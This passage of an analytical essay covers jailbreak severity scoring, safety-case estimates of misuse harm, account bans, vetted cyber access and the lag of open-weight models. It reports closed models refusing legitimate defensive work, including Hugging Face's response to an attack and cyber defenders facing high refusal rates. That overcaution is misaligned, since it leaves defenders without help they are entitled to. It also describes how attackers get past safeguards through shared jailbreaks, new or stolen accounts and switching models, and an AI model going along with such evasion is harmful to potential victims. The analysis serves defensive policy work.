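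Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026 and will test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### Developers grading their own failures

Anthropic proposed its scale within weeks of arguing that the Amazon jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. The scale gives great weight to whether an attacker could get the answer elsewhere, a consideration Anthropic also relied on in that argument. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but Anthropic was not a neutral author. The Forum has similar interests, since all its members develop AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

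The larger problem is that usually only the developer can score capability gain properly, because a grader needs access to both the jailbroken model and the same model without safeguards. The developer also has a strong reason to choose a low score if a high one could lead the government to withdraw its product. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the suspension might discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. The rule that graders may raise a level but not lower it gives little protection if the developer has already scored the capability gain as zero.

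Software companies also rate flaws in their own products, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent. But outside researchers can often examine a program and publish a different score. A lab can change a closed model's safeguards overnight, and then nobody outside can reproduce the jailbreak. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper argue that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Some findings may therefore never get a score.

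Independent graders could solve much of this problem. Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks to it and let it test the fixes. If government testers also scored the jailbreaks, a developer could no longer decide alone to dismiss a finding. This would work better if the government had no other disputes with the developer.

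CVSS also has limits as a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC, which helps organisations decide how to respond. The four scores for jailbreaks do not directly record whether anyone is already using the method, so the suspected Chinese use of Amazon's jailbreak would not have changed them. Graders using Anthropic's draft could still have raised the final level.

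### When the baseline moves

Both schemes compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. This is practical, because security staff would waste time if they treated Log4Shell as an emergency forever. It also avoids blocking useful defensive work on one model when attackers can do the same thing with another.

But a score can fall while the danger grows. Suppose a second company's model had learned to find Log4Shell a week after the first, before most organisations had patched their servers. More attackers could then have found the flaw, but each model's capability gain would have been lower because the other could find it too. If several companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, each could claim that its own jailbreaks gave attackers no new capability.

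Small increases in risk could also accumulate without any of them receiving a high score. Suppose each new model raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 10% over the last, and graders rate each increase as low. After 20 models, the risk would be about 6.7 times its starting level (1.1²⁰).

A jailbreak's score also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic said that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report without a jailbreak, which is a fairly strict test. If graders also counted what attackers could get by jailbreaking other models, the company with the weakest safeguards would lower the scores for everyone. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of four leading models to break in FAR.AI's tests, and SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum.

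Graders could publish a second score that compares each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. This score would show whether jailbroken models were becoming more dangerous over time. Labs could still use the first score, whose baseline changes as new tools become available, to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

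## Estimates of the harm that remains when safeguards sometimes fail

A lab that admits its models can be jailbroken can still argue that little harm will follow. It has to show that few people who want to do harm will find a jailbreak, that fewer will keep using it long enough to finish, and that most of those would fail anyway. Such a structured argument, with evidence for each step, is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the term from a British defence standard and describes two versions for AI misuse. In an inability case, the lab argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with a serious attack. Once tests show that the model is capable enough, the lab needs a control case, which relies on safeguards.

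### Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary lab. The lab has to show that expected harm from its model, such as deaths per year, will stay below a limit the lab has set. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

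Experts first write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers in any order they like, and the lab records how many each tester has after a given time. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the same model's reply without safeguards.

When testers do something that would have lost them an account, the lab tells them and adds time to their record instead of banning them, because constant bans would interrupt their search. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the lab's identity checks.

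The testers should be more skilled than the attackers, be free to buy jailbreaks on the black market, and own no shares in the company. The results are then likely to understate how long a real novice would need.

### Turning effort into expected harm

An attacker who spends time t on an attempt succeeds with probability p(t). Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a success, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to continue. The expected damage per year is

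R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, patient and impatient. The lab calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the model's uplift.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unprotected model, the work takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, which the lab estimates from the testers' results. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker is then exactly as likely to succeed as someone who spent r/Q days with the unprotected model:

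p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers from a model and can use two a day. Without safeguards, the attacker would finish in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, the attacker needs 90 days. If 20 in 100 attackers would persist for 30 days but only 2 in 100 would persist for 90, the safeguards stop 18 of the 20 who would otherwise have finished, even though attackers can still get every answer.

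The weak point is the estimate of how long attackers would persist, which comes from experts' judgement. If 10 in 100 attackers would persist for 90 days, the same safeguards would stop only half. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a lab can choose each one to overstate the risk. Their example also leaves out experts and well-funded groups, who need a separate case.

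### How long a jailbreak lasts

A published jailbreak could suddenly cut the delay to almost nothing. The imaginary lab therefore keeps testing after release, pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards against them every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the lab has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their attacks. In the example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a lab that acts within one month would be in time. Both figures are illustrative, and the argument works only for slow attacks. It may apply to a biological weapon that takes months to make, but in the GTG-1002 campaign Claude needed one to four hours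 to find and exploit a software flaw. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks to future work.

Restricting access is at least practical as a last resort, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general process, which the safety case builds on:

1. The lab states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
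2. It lists the safeguards that block harmful help, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, preferably with outside reviewers.

A lab could follow all five steps and still have no clear idea how much harm to expect. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers the safety case as one way to connect the test results to a decision about release.

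OpenAI makes a less numerical argument for GPT-5.6. It hypothesizes that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down. For cyberattacks, it focuses on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar bank intrusion.

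### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the parts of such an estimate fit together. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Share who get through | People per year |
|---|---|---|
| Try to use the model for a serious attack | | 1,000 |
| Find a working jailbreak | 5% | 50 |
| Finish before the lab bans them | 20% | 10 |
| Can then carry out an attack that was beyond them without the model | 2% | 0.2 |

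The result is one attack every five years on average. Without safeguards, all 1,000 people would reach the last stage and 20 a year would succeed. The safeguards therefore prevent 99% of the attacks, even though about one person a week finds a jailbreak.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Twice as many people try | 0.4 |
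| A more capable model raises the last share from 2% to 6% | 0.6 |
| Bans never stop anyone | 1.0 |
| Someone shares a jailbreak online, and 80% of attackers have it all year | 3.2 |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most important inputs are those that could change by the largest factor. Sharing jailbreaks has the largest effect here because it raises the proportion of attackers who have one from 5% to 80%. It might also encourage more people to attempt attacks.

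The expected number for the year then depends heavily on how quickly the lab responds. It falls from 3.2 to 0.45 if the lab blocks the shared jailbreak after a month, and to 0.26 if the lab blocks it after a week. If the jailbreak circulated privately for 100 days first, as one family of prompts did in the study by Shen and colleagues, the number would be about 1.0.

The number of people who try may be the hardest input to estimate, since the labs know only about the users they catch. If the true number were 10, the model would lead to one attack every 500 years. If it were 10,000, there would be two a year.

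### Bans, records and identity checks

Bans limit what an attacker can do with a jailbreak that already works. OpenAI may give an account that passes a risk threshold a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or close it. OpenAI may also act against work that could be legitimate, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, if the pattern suggests malicious intent.

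Many people reach a model through another company's app, where one account may serve thousands of users. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI admits account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may affect legitimate security work.

A ban sets an attacker back only by the time and money needed to get a new account. If each request in the earlier example of a 60-answer attack has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker would lose three accounts on average. If a new account takes an hour to open, the bans add three hours to the attack. If identity checks raise that to two weeks, the bans add six weeks. Stolen accounts would weaken this protection.

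A lab also needs records to connect requests made on different days. Anthropic keeps records for Fable 5 for 30 days, so if someone spreads an attack over three months, the early records might be deleted before the attack ends, unless the lab keeps suspicious ones for longer. Some business customers want no retention because their prompts contain trade secrets or personal data. OpenAI approves this separately from access to its less restricted cyber models. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

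### Vetted access to sensitive abilities

Identity checks also let a lab give honest specialists help that it withholds from the public. Many cyber defenders had been running into high refusal rates before OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme for them in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the external safeguards that block defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits:

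| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests because the model's own refusal training still applied. But an attacker who got into a Red account would hardly need a jailbreak.

OpenAI therefore checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal assurances about the work. From September 2026 it also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords much less useful. The keys don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model. OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards add risk but considers that risk worth taking to help defenders.

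OpenAI has since tightened the rules for its newer models. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. Reducing them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. A similar programme gives vetted biology organisations more help with dual-use research, though the most dangerous requests remain blocked.

### Moving to another model

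These measures protect only the lab's own models. An attacker can go to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or wait until open-weight models, which anyone can download, are good enough.

Open-weight models are currently months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

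Other estimates of the lag are longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months, partly because of American controls on chips. These figures don't measure the lag in hacking or biology, which could be longer or shorter.

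The lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits what one lab can achieve. In the worked example, 20 attacks would be expected over the year without safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of attacks while attackers depend on the closed model, but every attacker switches to an open-weight model after three months. The expected number of attacks is then 0.05 in the first three months and 15 in the other nine, so the safeguards prevent only about a quarter of the year's attacks. With a six-month lag, they prevent about half.

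This is probably too pessimistic about the open model, because some attackers would lack the skill or computing power to run it. It also leaves out the time defenders gain from the delay, which may be the main benefit of a single lab's safeguards. Each new closed model brings another such delay.

The lag also affects how a lab should interpret its safety case. When a competitor releases a dangerous open-weight model, the risk that exists without the lab's model rises. The uplift, meaning the risk the lab's model adds, can then fall below the lab's limit even though the public is in more danger.

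Closed models' safeguards can also lead defenders to use open models. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, came under cyberattack, leading closed models refused to help it, so the company used the open model GLM instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article based on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

### Linked attempts and rare catastrophes

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent of each other. This is doubtful because one shared jailbreak can help hundreds of attackers at once. Such sharing may not change the average number of attacks, but it makes that average much harder to estimate from past experience.

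With 0.2 independent attacks expected per year, a lab would have a 37% chance of seeing none in five years. If attacks instead happened only when a jailbreak spread widely, in one year out of 16, and such years averaged 3.2 attacks, the long-run average would still be 0.2 a year. But the chance of seeing no attacks in five years would rise to 73%. A lab that tested its safeguards only in years without attacks would badly underestimate the risk.

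The stages of an attack may be linked as well. People who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at avoiding bans. If 60% of them finish in time, instead of the 20% in the example, the expected harm triples.

Past cases are even less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophes. An attack that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 10,000, and one death a year if its chance is one in a million. The public has had ChatGPT for about four years without such an attack. That record was 99.96% likely under the first assumption and 99.9996% likely under the second, so it is almost no help in choosing between them.

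Labs therefore must rely on expert judgement for the inputs that matter most. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model. They also warn that a lab that assumes the worst at every step may keep raising false alarms. The model is more useful for comparing measures, such as faster repairs and stricter identity checks, than for showing that the total risk is acceptable.

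### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. E-mail scanners, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in *AI safety is not a model property*, and lists of malicious websites can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. In biology, many companies that make DNA to order check requests against the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, so someone with perfect instructions from a chatbot might still fail to get the material.

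In the worked example, such defences reduce the 2% share who can carry out an attack. Halving that share cuts the expected number of attacks in the year with a three-month lag from about 15 to 7.5, while making the closed model impossible to jailbreak would prevent only 0.05 attacks. This comparison assumes that attackers can switch to another model. If no other model could do the job, the lab's safeguards would prevent more attacks than these defences.

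Narayanan and Kapoor also want everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These standards could catch some attackers who switch to open-weight models, because the largest ones are too big for most people to run at home. They would not reach a group with its own computers, or a host in a country that ignored the rules.

Screening has a similar gap, since a customer turned away by one DNA company may find another that doesn't check. In cybersecurity, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or central program, of a popular operating system. These flaws could let an attacker gain greater control of a computer. Somebody still has to repair each one, and users then have to install the updates.

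Other kinds of misuse have no obvious outside defence. A romance scammer may reach a lonely person through an ordinary dating app. In Mali, the state itself used the surveillance platform built with Claude, so it was unlikely to block the platform.

These defences also shift a burden from AI companies to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of realistic fake videos, which force people to change how they judge whether a recording is authentic. They believe developers should bear some of this burden, but say there is no legal way to make them do so.
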